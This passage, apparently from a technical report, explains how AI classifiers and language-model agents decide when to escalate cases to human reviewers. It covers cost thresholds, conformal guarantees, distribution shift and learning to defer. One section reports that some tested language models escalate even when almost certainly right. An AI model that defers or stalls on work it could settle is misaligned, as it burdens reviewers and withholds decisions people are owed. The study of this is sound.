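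The predictor uses three groups of features. The first comes from the token probabilities and includes the highest probability, the gap between the top two, the entropy *H*, and 2^*H*, which expresses entropy as a number of equally likely choices. The system computes these over the five most likely tokens and again over the valid digits alone. The second group is the model's stated confidence, as a number and as a band from "very low" to "very high". The third is a pair of flags for the two inconclusive answers.

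Ridge regression then combines the features. For each past case *i*, let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the language model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let *f*ᵢ be the list of features. The method finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − (*w* · *f*ᵢ + *b*))² + λ‖*w*‖²

The last term penalises large weights, which helps when features overlap as much as entropy and highest probability do. A calibration step then turns the result into a probability that the language model is right. The system escalates cases where this probability is below a threshold chosen on separate data.

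Bachar and colleagues tested nine models on two datasets. One contains 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other contains 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering violence, drugs and children's content. The table gives the AUROC of the best single score (highest probability, gap or entropy) and of the error predictor. Two models have no results for text.

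| Model | Text: best single score | Text: error predictor | Video: best single score | Video: error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
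| Qwen3-14B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The predictor improved the ranking for all seven models on text, though only slightly for some. On video, it improved the ranking for three of nine models. The video test set had only 45 errors, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o mini gained most on text. Its F1 score for picking out correct decisions, which combines precision and recall, rose from 81% to 94%. Escalations fell from 331 to 148, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

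The cost formula overstates that saving because it counts each caught error twice. It charges only for missed errors, then also subtracts the cost of the caught ones. The published scores imply that the predictor caught 105 of 150 errors, while the best single score caught 117 but needed more than twice as many reviews. At the paper's cost ratio, with $1 per missed error and $0.64 per review, the total cost is about $140 with the predictor, $245 with the single score and $150 with no escalation.

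In the marketplace, reviews are much cheaper relative to errors. At $0.50 a review and $5 an error, the same decisions would cost $299 with the predictor, $331 with the single score and $750 without escalation. The predictor's main benefit is catching nearly as many errors as the single score with far fewer reviews. On video, the predictor cost more than never escalating for two of the nine models, even under the paper's own cost formula.

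Removing any group of features raised costs. Token probabilities were the most important group for most models, and leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%. Bachar and colleagues tried having the models write out three reasoning steps before answering, but this inflated confidence and harmed calibration, so they used direct answers for all their reported results.

### Missing evidence and unclear policy

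The two inconclusive answers call for different responses. When evidence is missing, such as when a handbag's photographs don't show the stitching, Bachar and colleagues propose sending the case to senior reviewers. In other cases the policy is unclear, such as when the rules don't say whether a homemade herbal remedy counts as a prescription drug. A reviewer who decides such a case alone is in effect making up a rule, and Bachar and colleagues propose using these cases to update the guidelines.

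This division is useful because one clearer rule can settle many later cases. However, the experiments tested only whether the flags help predict errors, not whether the routing improves decisions. The flags were also rare, appearing in under 5% of cases. Whoever receives a case with missing evidence, senior or not, also needs to be able to ask the seller for more.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

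The most serious failure is a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. This often happens with inputs unlike the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures, and on cancer scans from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the inputs changed more, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below the ideal, because the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

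Overall figures can hide the problem. Suppose 5,000 of the marketplace's listings score about 0.99 and 50 of them are wrong. Sellers then post 100 counterfeits of a new gadget, and the classifier scores all of them 0.99 as "allowed". Accuracy among listings scoring about 0.99 falls only from 99% to 97.1%, and the number of escalations doesn't change. A reliability diagram for new gadgets alone would show accuracy near zero at a score of 0.99. The company should draw separate diagrams by product type, seller age and week. It also needs labels for listings that no reviewer saw, which audit samples provide.

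Asking a language model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this either, because the model may repeat its mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that kept the same meaning across 15 further answers. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. On science questions with one Llama model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between answers and 0.46 for errors that did not.

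A second model from another family helps more. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model consistently repeated an error. Tan and colleagues trained one error detector on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer, and another on the internal activity of a second model reading the same answer. In one test, adding the second detector raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.879. The method needs access to the models' internals. A marketplace without that access could run two models and escalate whenever they disagree, but it would have to test this simpler rule itself.

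Another remedy is to train the escalation rule on simulated changes. Fisch and colleagues altered training examples in many ways and trained a separate model to withhold predictions whose confidence was likely to be unreliable. Across image and lung cancer tasks, this reduced calibration error among the remaining predictions by 18–25% compared with typical rules that use confidence alone. The benefit depends on how well the simulated changes prepare the model for real ones, some of which, such as the arrival of a new product, can't be simulated in advance.

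Giving a model better information can help more than improving its confidence score. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. A system that searched for relevant evidence was right 89.3% of the time.

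None of these remedies catches every confident error, so some cases should go to reviewers regardless of their score. For example, the marketplace could send reviewers a fixed share of listings from any new product category until it has enough labels to test the classifier on that category.

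## Setting the threshold for escalation

Once the marketplace has a confidence score that picks out errors, it has to decide how low the score must be for a person to take over. C. K. Chow's classic answer, from 1970, is to compare the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake.

### Chow's rule

Let *e* be the chance that the model's answer on a case is wrong. Acting on the answer costs *e* × (error cost) on average. Escalating costs one review, provided the reviewer is always right. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

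*e* > review cost ÷ error cost

In the marketplace, this cut-off is $0.50 ÷ $5 = 0.10. A calibrated confidence score equals 1 − *e*, so the threshold is 0.90.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. A listing at 0.96 and one at 0.99 get the same treatment, so calibration matters most for scores near the 0.90 threshold. With only two classes, the higher probability is at least 0.5, so escalation is never worthwhile if a review costs more than half as much as a mistake.

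Suppose a day's listings fall into five bands:

| Listings a day | Model's error rate | Errors | Cost of those errors | Cost of reviewing the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.3% | 21 | $105 | $3,500 |
| 1,200 | 3% | 36 | $180 | $600 |
| 600 | 7% | 42 | $210 | $300 |
| 500 | 15% | 75 | $375 | $250 |
| 700 | 35% | 245 | $1,225 | $350 |

Without review, the model makes 419 errors, which cost $2,095. Reviewing a band saves money only if its errors cost more than its reviews, which is true of the last two bands. Escalating both uses all 1,200 of the day's available reviews and leaves 99 errors, for a total cost of $1,095 in reviews and remaining errors.

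Real reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer errs with probability *h*, escalating a case costs one review plus *h* × (error cost), and the cut-off becomes

*e* > (review cost ÷ error cost) + *h*

If reviewers err on 10% of cases, the cut-off rises to 0.20 and the threshold falls to 0.80. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the same formula for an AI agent that can hand its task to a more senior but fallible agent. The next table shows the daily cost of each policy with both kinds of reviewer.

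| Bands escalated | Reviews | Errors left, perfect reviewers | Total cost | Errors left, reviewers wrong on 10% | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 419 | $2,095 | 419 | $2,095 |
| 35% | 700 | 174 | $1,220 | 244 | $1,570 |
| 15% and 35% | 1,200 | 99 | $1,095 | 219 | $1,695 |
| 7%, 15% and 35% | 1,800 | 57 | $1,185 | 237 | $2,085 |

With the fallible reviewers, the cheapest policy is to escalate only the last band. In the 15% band, they would make 50 errors compared with the model's 75, so reviews would cost $250 and save only $125 in mistakes. Planning tools often leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for instance, deliberately assumes that reviewers are always right. A company that assumed the same here would escalate the 15% band too and overspend by $125 a day.

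### Getting the costs right

When a missed counterfeit and a wrongly blocked handbag cost different amounts, the model's "allow" and "block" decisions need separate cut-offs. If a missed counterfeit cost $20 and a wrong block cost $2, the company should escalate an "allow" decision when the chance of error exceeds 0.025 and a "block" decision when it exceeds 0.25.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applied such a rule to a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. It assumed that a missed warm day is 100 times as bad as a review, and a false alarm three times as bad. The cut-offs were 0.01 for days the classifier called safe and 0.333 for days it called too warm.

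Their experiment also shows that a better ranking does not always save money. An error predictor built from six groups of signals ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it cost 0.567 review units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule applied to the confidence score. Rare, expensive errors push the cut-off into the range where data are scarcest. Here, the predictor had to distinguish a risk just under 1% from one just over it after training on only 1,195 days, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%.

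Someone still has to estimate the cost of a mistake. Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly pay, and the cost of an undetected error as the revenue lost when customers leave. They then tried a range of thresholds on held-out cases and kept the one with the lowest cost. Testing thresholds this way is a sensible check on Chow's rule even when the costs are well known, because it shows how a threshold works on the scores the system actually produces.

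Biased scores shift the effective threshold without anyone noticing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that if every score is too high by an amount *μ*, a threshold *t* acts like *t* − *μ*, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the marketplace's scores were 0.06 too high, listings in the 15% band would score 0.91 instead of 0.85, and no reviewer would see them. With perfect reviewers, that would cost the company $125 a day.

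### A cap on selective risk

Some harms have no agreed monetary value. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that mistakes and reviews may be measured in different units, as when a mistake harms someone's health and a review takes minutes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that a system should treat a severe harm of this kind as a limit it must respect, rather than trade it against savings.

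The company can then cap selective risk, the error rate among the cases the model decides, and let the model decide as many cases as the cap allows. Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a single cut-off on the chance of error, except that the system may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cut-off.

Under a 1% cap, the marketplace's model could decide the two safest bands and 416 of the 600 listings in the 7% band. Reviewers would get the other 1,384 listings, which is more than they can handle. Under a 2% cap, the model could decide everything except 664 listings in the riskiest band.

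A cap on selective risk limits the average error rate across the cases the model keeps, whereas Chow's cut-off applies to each case, and the two are easy to confuse. The 0.90 threshold produces a selective risk of 1.1%, not 10%, because most listings above it have error rates far below 10%. The 2% cap leaves every listing in the 15% band with the model because the 7,000 easy listings bring the average down, even though reviewing that band saves money if reviewers are reliable.

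The company also has to estimate selective risk from a sample, and a lucky sample makes a threshold look safer than it is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, add a margin for this. Suppose a threshold lets the model decide *m* labelled cases and *k* of them are wrong. Their method finds the error rate *b* at which a result this good or better would have only a small probability *δ*:

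Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = *δ*

Here C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *m*. If *b* is below the cap, the method tries a lower threshold; otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each additional threshold tried raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the method divides *δ* among the attempts.

Suppose the marketplace tested one threshold on 1,000 listings that the model decides and found 11 errors. At *δ* = 0.05, *b* would be about 1.8%, so the marketplace could promise a selective risk below 2% but not below 1.5%. To promise a risk below 1%, it would need at least 299 such listings, even with no errors.

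Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method, with about 5,000 labelled images and *δ* = 0.001, on an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a 1% cap on the error rate, the classifier decided 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of them wrong. With a 5% cap, it decided 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong.

With fewer labels, the margin means escalating more cases. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) certified thresholds for a similar classifier while correcting for 315 candidate rules. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% cap, the best of five scores let the classifier decide 84.8% of images, with an observed error rate of 2.05%. A looser threshold would probably have met the cap too, but certification requires a margin. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not certify any threshold. Under that correction, even a threshold with no errors needs 171 accepted images to certify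 5%. The study used one dataset and one training run, so the exact figures are less useful than the pattern. A company should decide how many thresholds it will test before it looks at the labels, and keep the number small.

### A fixed review capacity

The number of reviewers often limits how many cases a company can escalate. The company then ranks cases by the expected saving from a review and escalates from the top until it has no reviews left or the saving reaches zero. For perfect reviewers, the expected saving is *e* × (error cost) − (review cost). Yu and colleagues prove that this procedure minimises cost under the limit, and that each extra review is worth no more than the one before it.

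In the marketplace, a review saves $1.25 in the 35% band and $0.25 in the 15% band, but loses $0.15 in the 7% band. With 900 reviews a day, the company should use 700 on the 35% band and 200 on the 15% band. Even if it hires more people, it should not use more than 1,200 a day on escalation, because reviews in the 7% band lose money.

*A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes every such policy as a ranking of cases by their chance of being wrong. That holds only if all errors cost the same. If a missed counterfeit costs $20 and a wrong block costs $2, a listing with a 5% chance of being a missed counterfeit should be reviewed before one with a 30% chance of being a wrong block, because its expected cost is $1 rather than $0.60.

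The quality of the ranking matters most when the review budget is tight. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested ways of picking out doubtful pixels in images. At a 10% review budget, the weakest combination of score and selection rule removed 14.7% of errors, and the strongest removed 43.2%.

The marketplace cannot rank a day's listings until the day is over. It must either hold a listing posted at nine in the morning until then or estimate from recent days which threshold will fill its capacity. If it estimates, it should expect to miss the target on unusual days.

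### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold that guarantees an error rate for the next case. The guarantee holds for any data distribution, even if the confidence score is poor. Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from an unchanging source satisfy this assumption.

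Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, use a version called conformal risk control to decide how much of a language model's reasoning to keep. The same formula works for escalation. Call a listing a failure at a given threshold if the model decides it and gets it wrong. With *n* labelled listings and a target *α*, the company picks the lowest threshold at which

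(1 + failures) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 999 labelled listings and a target of 1%, it may accept up to 9 failures. The added 1 allows for the next listing. If that listing also fails at the chosen threshold, it is one of at most 10 failures among 1,000. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the last to arrive, so the chance that the last one fails is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The argument works because lowering the threshold can only add failures.

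This guarantee limits errors as a share of all listings, not just the ones the model decides. If the model decided only 100 of the 10,000 listings and got every one wrong, the system would still meet a 1% target. A company that wants to limit selective risk, the share of decided listings that the model gets wrong, needs a different calculation. Yu and Liu (2026) explain in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* that this is harder because both the number of errors and the number of decided listings change with the threshold.

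*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) removes the ratio by assigning each case a value: 1 − *α* if the model decides it wrongly, −*α* if the model decides it correctly, and 0 if it is escalated. Selective risk is at most *α* exactly when the average value is at most zero. Lowering the threshold can move this average either way, so the simple proof no longer works, and the paper relies instead on a limit to how much one extra case can change the result. Yu and Liu also certify that the model decides at least a minimum share of cases, since a system that escalates nearly everything can meet a cap on selective risk without being useful.

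The conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labelled listings, so one unlucky set can give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound limits the chance of this, which makes it the better choice for a company that will set its threshold once and leave it for months. Neither method guarantees the error rate for a particular listing or type of product.

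### How distribution shift breaks each method

| Method | What the company supplies | What it assumes | What goes wrong under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Costs of a review and an error | Calibrated scores; known reviewer accuracy | Scores are too high, so bad cases pass the threshold |
| Cap on selective risk | A maximum error rate and labelled cases | New cases come from the same source | The error rate exceeds the cap |
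| Fixed capacity | A number of reviews | Scores still rank errors | Workload stays the same while errors rise |
| Conformal threshold | A target and labelled cases | Exchangeability | The guarantee no longer applies |

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail. The study tested two small language models, which choose from a list of options, on nine kinds of changed data, such as bank queries with 77 possible topics, with three training runs each. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers the model gave.

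| Method | Smaller model: tests over target, out of 27 | Larger model: tests over target, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 3 |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 | 5 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 | 9 |

A conformal prediction set is a list of answers built to include the right one at a chosen rate. Here the model answered only when the list had a single entry. The chosen rate applies across all cases, not just the ones the model answers, so the sets would be a poor way to cap selective risk (the error rate among answered cases) even without distribution shift.

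On two of the changed datasets, no threshold would have helped much, because even the 5% of answers in which the smaller model was most confident were wrong 30–60% of the time. A stricter target of 5% didn't help either. Most thresholds based only on ordinary data could not be certified at that target because there were too few labels, and the system then escalated everything. Using the stricter of two thresholds, certified on different kinds of data, gave the fewest failures at the 10% target (three and two of 27). Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test, but it takes little effort to try.

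Chow's rule escalated far too few cases when Yu and colleagues moved their river classifier to ten other measuring stations. The classifier was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, but the rule escalated only 8.2% to 35.6% of them. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs flagged every day at every station. Sending every day to review had the lowest cost of the policies at eight stations, assuming unlimited reviewers who made no mistakes. Such a check is useful as an alarm, but a busy team can't use it to decide which cases to review first.

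Changing how the model runs can also make a threshold unreliable, even if the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions fixed and varied settings such as the model's numerical precision and the randomness of its output. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On a hard multiple-choice test, they did so when the settings matched those used for calibration, but they contained it only 64% of the time on average when the settings differed. A company that compresses its model to save money should therefore set the threshold again.

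Checking the AUROC is not enough to detect these failures. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) applied thresholds from clear weather to a car's laser-based object detector in rain. Some thresholds no longer met their limit, although the AUROC did not fall. That result treats frames as independent, but frames from the same drive are not. When they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to show that any threshold met its limit. The marketplace has the same problem if 50 of its labelled listings come from one seller, because they provide much less evidence than 50 listings from different sellers.

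Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed. But *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that if the relation between inputs and correct answers may have changed too, only new labels can restore a guarantee. Audit samples can supply these labels.

### Letting a language model decide when to escalate

Many agents have no explicit threshold. Their developers let the language model choose whether to act or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families to find the threshold this implies. The main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The right answer in each case was what people had actually done.

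Each model received a case with a hint from a simple statistical rule and the rule's accuracy. For example, the hint might say that applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans 91% of the time. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

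The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, for example, though it belongs to the same family as GPT-5-mini. The thresholds come from straight lines fitted to sometimes erratic data, so small differences mean little, but the fit is unlikely to explain the 38-point gap between these two models.

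The models' implicit estimates of their own accuracy were also wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and calculated the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. It was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but the implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some comments.

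They then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the best threshold a 75% chance of being correct. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

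Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs barely helped unless it also reasoned before choosing. With both stated costs and reasoning, the two models still made the more expensive choice in roughly one case in five and one in eight. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so these rates are approximate.

Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost 100% of the time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the hint, it was right only about 84% of the time on the two tasks tested. It invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in otherwise correct arithmetic.

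So the fine-tuned model had learned Chow's rule but not how to estimate its own chance of error. Teaching a model the rule helps little without a reliable estimate, and a developer who has one can apply the rule in one line of ordinary code, which is cheaper and easier to check than a fine-tuned model. Letting the model decide whether to escalate makes more sense when its actions are too varied for anyone to list their costs in advance. Even then, the developer should measure the model's implicit threshold before deployment and again after each change of model.

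### Conditions that favour escalation

Escalation depends on detecting likely errors in advance. Reviewing is worthwhile here because 320 of the marketplace's 419 errors fall among 1,200 listings. If the errors were spread evenly over all its listings, each review would cost $0.50 and prevent $0.21 of mistakes, so the best policy would be to escalate nothing.

The case also has to be able to wait for a reviewer. When Patel and Jung's detector rejects an uncertain detection, nobody can check it in time, and if the detection was correct, the car's planning software gets no report of a real vehicle ahead. A handbag listing can wait an hour, but the review cost should include the sales lost to the delay. If the seller and the site lose $0.30 in sales, a review costs $0.80 in total. The cut-off rises to 0.16, and the 15% band is no longer worth reviewing. The length of the wait depends on how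 the company runs its queue.

Reviewers must do better than the model on the cases they receive, and a low cut-off makes this harder. In the river study, the classifier was already right on 93% of the days that the error predictor escalated, so simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. Very uncertain cases can also be a problem, because listings that confuse the model may confuse people too. If reviewers erred on 30% of the marketplace's riskiest band instead of 10%, their reviews would cost $350 and prevent only 35 mistakes there, worth $175. A trial should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy separately in each band.

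## Choosing who reviews a case and how many reviewers it gets

A confidence threshold works best if reviewers are about equally accurate on every case they receive. But a listing that is hard for the marketplace's classifier may be even harder for a reviewer, and different reviewers struggle with different listings. A system can account for these differences when it decides whether to escalate a case, whom to send it to, and whether one review is enough.

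### Comparing the model with the reviewer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a trained rule chooses whether the model or a person decides each case. In the paper's example, a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on the model's confidence would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the model should decide them despite its uncertainty.

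Training minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the system did on past cases. Here the loss on each case depends on who decided it:

- if the model keeps the case: 1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right
- if the system sends the case to a person: 1 if the person is wrong, 0 if they are right, plus *q*

The extra term *q* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, which is 0.10 in the marketplace.

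Among cases that look alike to the system, let *e* be the share the model gets wrong and *h* the share the reviewer gets wrong. Keeping such a case costs *e* on average and sending it costs *h* + *q*, so if each decision affects only its own case, the ideal rule is to send the case when

*e* > *h* + *q*

This is Chow's rule for fallible reviewers, except that *h* varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues prove that when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer becomes ordinary rejection, with a fixed penalty for each escalation.

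Suppose the classifier has a 30% chance of being wrong on each of two listings, so letting it decide either one costs $1.50 on average. Reviewers are wrong on 5% of listings like the first, so sending it to a reviewer costs $0.75 ($0.50 for the review and $0.25 in expected mistakes). The second is a kind of fake that fools reviewers 25% of the time, so sending it costs $1.75. The classifier should send the first listing and decide the second itself, even though its confidence is the same for both.

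### Training with a substitute loss

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss above counts whole mistakes, so a small step usually leaves it unchanged, and training can't use it to tell which direction is better. Training therefore needs a smooth substitute, ideally a consistent one, meaning that minimizing it gives the same decisions as the ideal rule.

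Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found the first consistent substitute for problems with more than two classes. They treat "defer" as one more class, so a model with ten classes gets eleven outputs. All the outputs are probabilities *p* that add up to 1. When a review costs nothing, the loss on each training case is

−log *p*(right answer) − [reviewer right] × log *p*(defer)

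The bracket is 1 if the reviewer got this case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for the right answer. The second term rewards it for deferring, but only on cases like those the reviewer gets right.

When the training loss is at its minimum, the class outputs are proportional to the true probability of each class, and the "defer" output is proportional to the reviewer's chance of being right. Suppose a listing is prohibited with probability 0.7 and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. The values for "prohibited", "allowed" and "defer" are then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, and dividing each by their sum, 1.8, gives outputs of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. The system defers because that output is the highest, and the ideal rule also requires deferring here. Mozannar and Sontag give a more general version that includes the cost of a review.

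The choice of substitute matters in practice. They also tested one based on Madras and colleagues' approach, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed constant, so the system learned never to defer.

A simpler alternative is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and compare the reviewer's probability of being right with the classifier's. This also leads to the ideal rule if both models are good enough. Joint training works better when the classifier is small or data are scarce, because the classifier can be fitted mainly to the cases it will keep. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the simpler method reached 62.3%.

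The advantage was smaller in a test with more data and reviewers modelled on real people. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average person by sampling from the labels that about 50 people had given each photograph. Joint training was right on 96.3% of images and the simpler method on 95.1%, but joint training sent 48% of images to the person, compared with 21% for the simpler method. At the marketplace's prices, the extra reviews would cost about $14 per 100 images and prevent about $6 of mistakes. The training assumed that reviews were free, so a rule trained with the real cost might do better. In a hate speech test with simulated reviewers, the two methods nearly tied.

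That test also showed that adding a fair reviewer can make a system less fair. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The simulated reviewer's gap was only 3 points, but when the simpler method combined the reviewer with the classifier, the gap grew to 45 points. Joint training did not do significantly better. A company should therefore measure error rates by group for the whole system, because the separate rates for the model and the reviewers do not predict the combined rates.

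### Several reviewers with different skills

With several reviewers, the system estimates the expected cost of each option and picks the lowest. In this example, the marketplace employs a handbag specialist who is more expensive than a general reviewer:

| Who decides | Review cost | Chance of error on a handbag | Total expected cost | Chance of error on a medicine | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
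| Classifier | $0 | 30% | $1.50 | 30% | $1.50 |
| General reviewer | $0.50 | 15% | $1.25 | 15% | $1.25 |
| Handbag specialist | $0.80 | 4% | $1.00 | 25% | $2.05 |

The handbag should go to the specialist and the medicine to the general reviewer.

Mozannar and Sontag's loss extends to this setting with one "defer" output for each reviewer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the guarantees for such losses don't ensure that minimising the loss will find a rule that makes no mistakes, even if one exists among the kind the company is training.

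Data are usually a bigger obstacle. Standard methods need every reviewer's answer on every training case, and the company has to retrain the rule when somebody joins or leaves. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids this by using conformal prediction sets, which list the possible answers for each case. If the list has only one answer, the system accepts it. If it has several, the system sends the case to the reviewer who has been most accurate on cases where both the right answer and the reviewer's answer were on that list.

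For instance, if the list contains "allowed" and "counterfeit", a reviewer's mistakes about medicines do not count against them. But if the marketplace's only labels were "allowed" and "prohibited", every doubtful listing would have the same two-item list and go to the same reviewer. To benefit from the method, the company would need finer labels, such as the reason for a ban.

Bary and colleagues tested the method with three models on two sets of images:

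| | CIFAR10-H (everyday photographs) | HAM10000 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Based on real annotators, with simulated labels for the training images | Nine simulated reviewers |
| Labels per reviewer, conformal method | 1,500 | 840 |
| Labels per reviewer, learned rules | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Accuracy against the best learned rule | 0.3 points lower on average | Higher with two of the three models |
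| Share of cases sent to people | 49–64%, against 100% for the learned rules | 32–39%, against 7–15% for the strongest learned rule |

On CIFAR10-H, the learned rules sent every image to a person, so the conformal method saved reviewers a lot of work for a small loss of accuracy. On skin lesions, the conformal method needed more reviews than the strongest learned rule, partly because training that rule had also improved the classifier.

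The paper's main claim is that its method needs up to 91.3% fewer reviewer labels than a learned rule. This compares 1,500 labels with 17,196, the low end of the estimate for how many a learned rule needs to outperform the method on CIFAR10-H. If the learned rule starts from a trained classifier, the low end is 11,407 and the reduction is 87%. The method also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at all cases within a class, so it could not learn, for example, that someone recognises fake leather bags but not fake canvas ones.

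A deferral rule has few past answers to learn from when a reviewer is new. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained one model on many reviewers to predict a person's mistakes from a few of their past answers. They then used its predictions as extra training data for the deferral rule. They tried as few as 20 labelled examples per reviewer, and as they added more, accuracy quickly approached that of a rule trained on complete records. Their ten simulated reviewers were perfect on some classes and always wrong on the rest. Real people's mistakes are less regular, so a company will probably need more examples.

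### Reviewers who drift, tire or have a queue

The ideal rule assumes that each decision affects only its own case, which is not true if every review tires the reviewer or lengthens a queue. The rule also goes out of date when a reviewer's skill changes. Several methods from 2026 address these problems, but their main tests all used simulated reviewers.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, made the deferral rule take into account whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell during a session as it had for three real annotators. The new rule was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When they replayed the 200 answers each annotator had actually given, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

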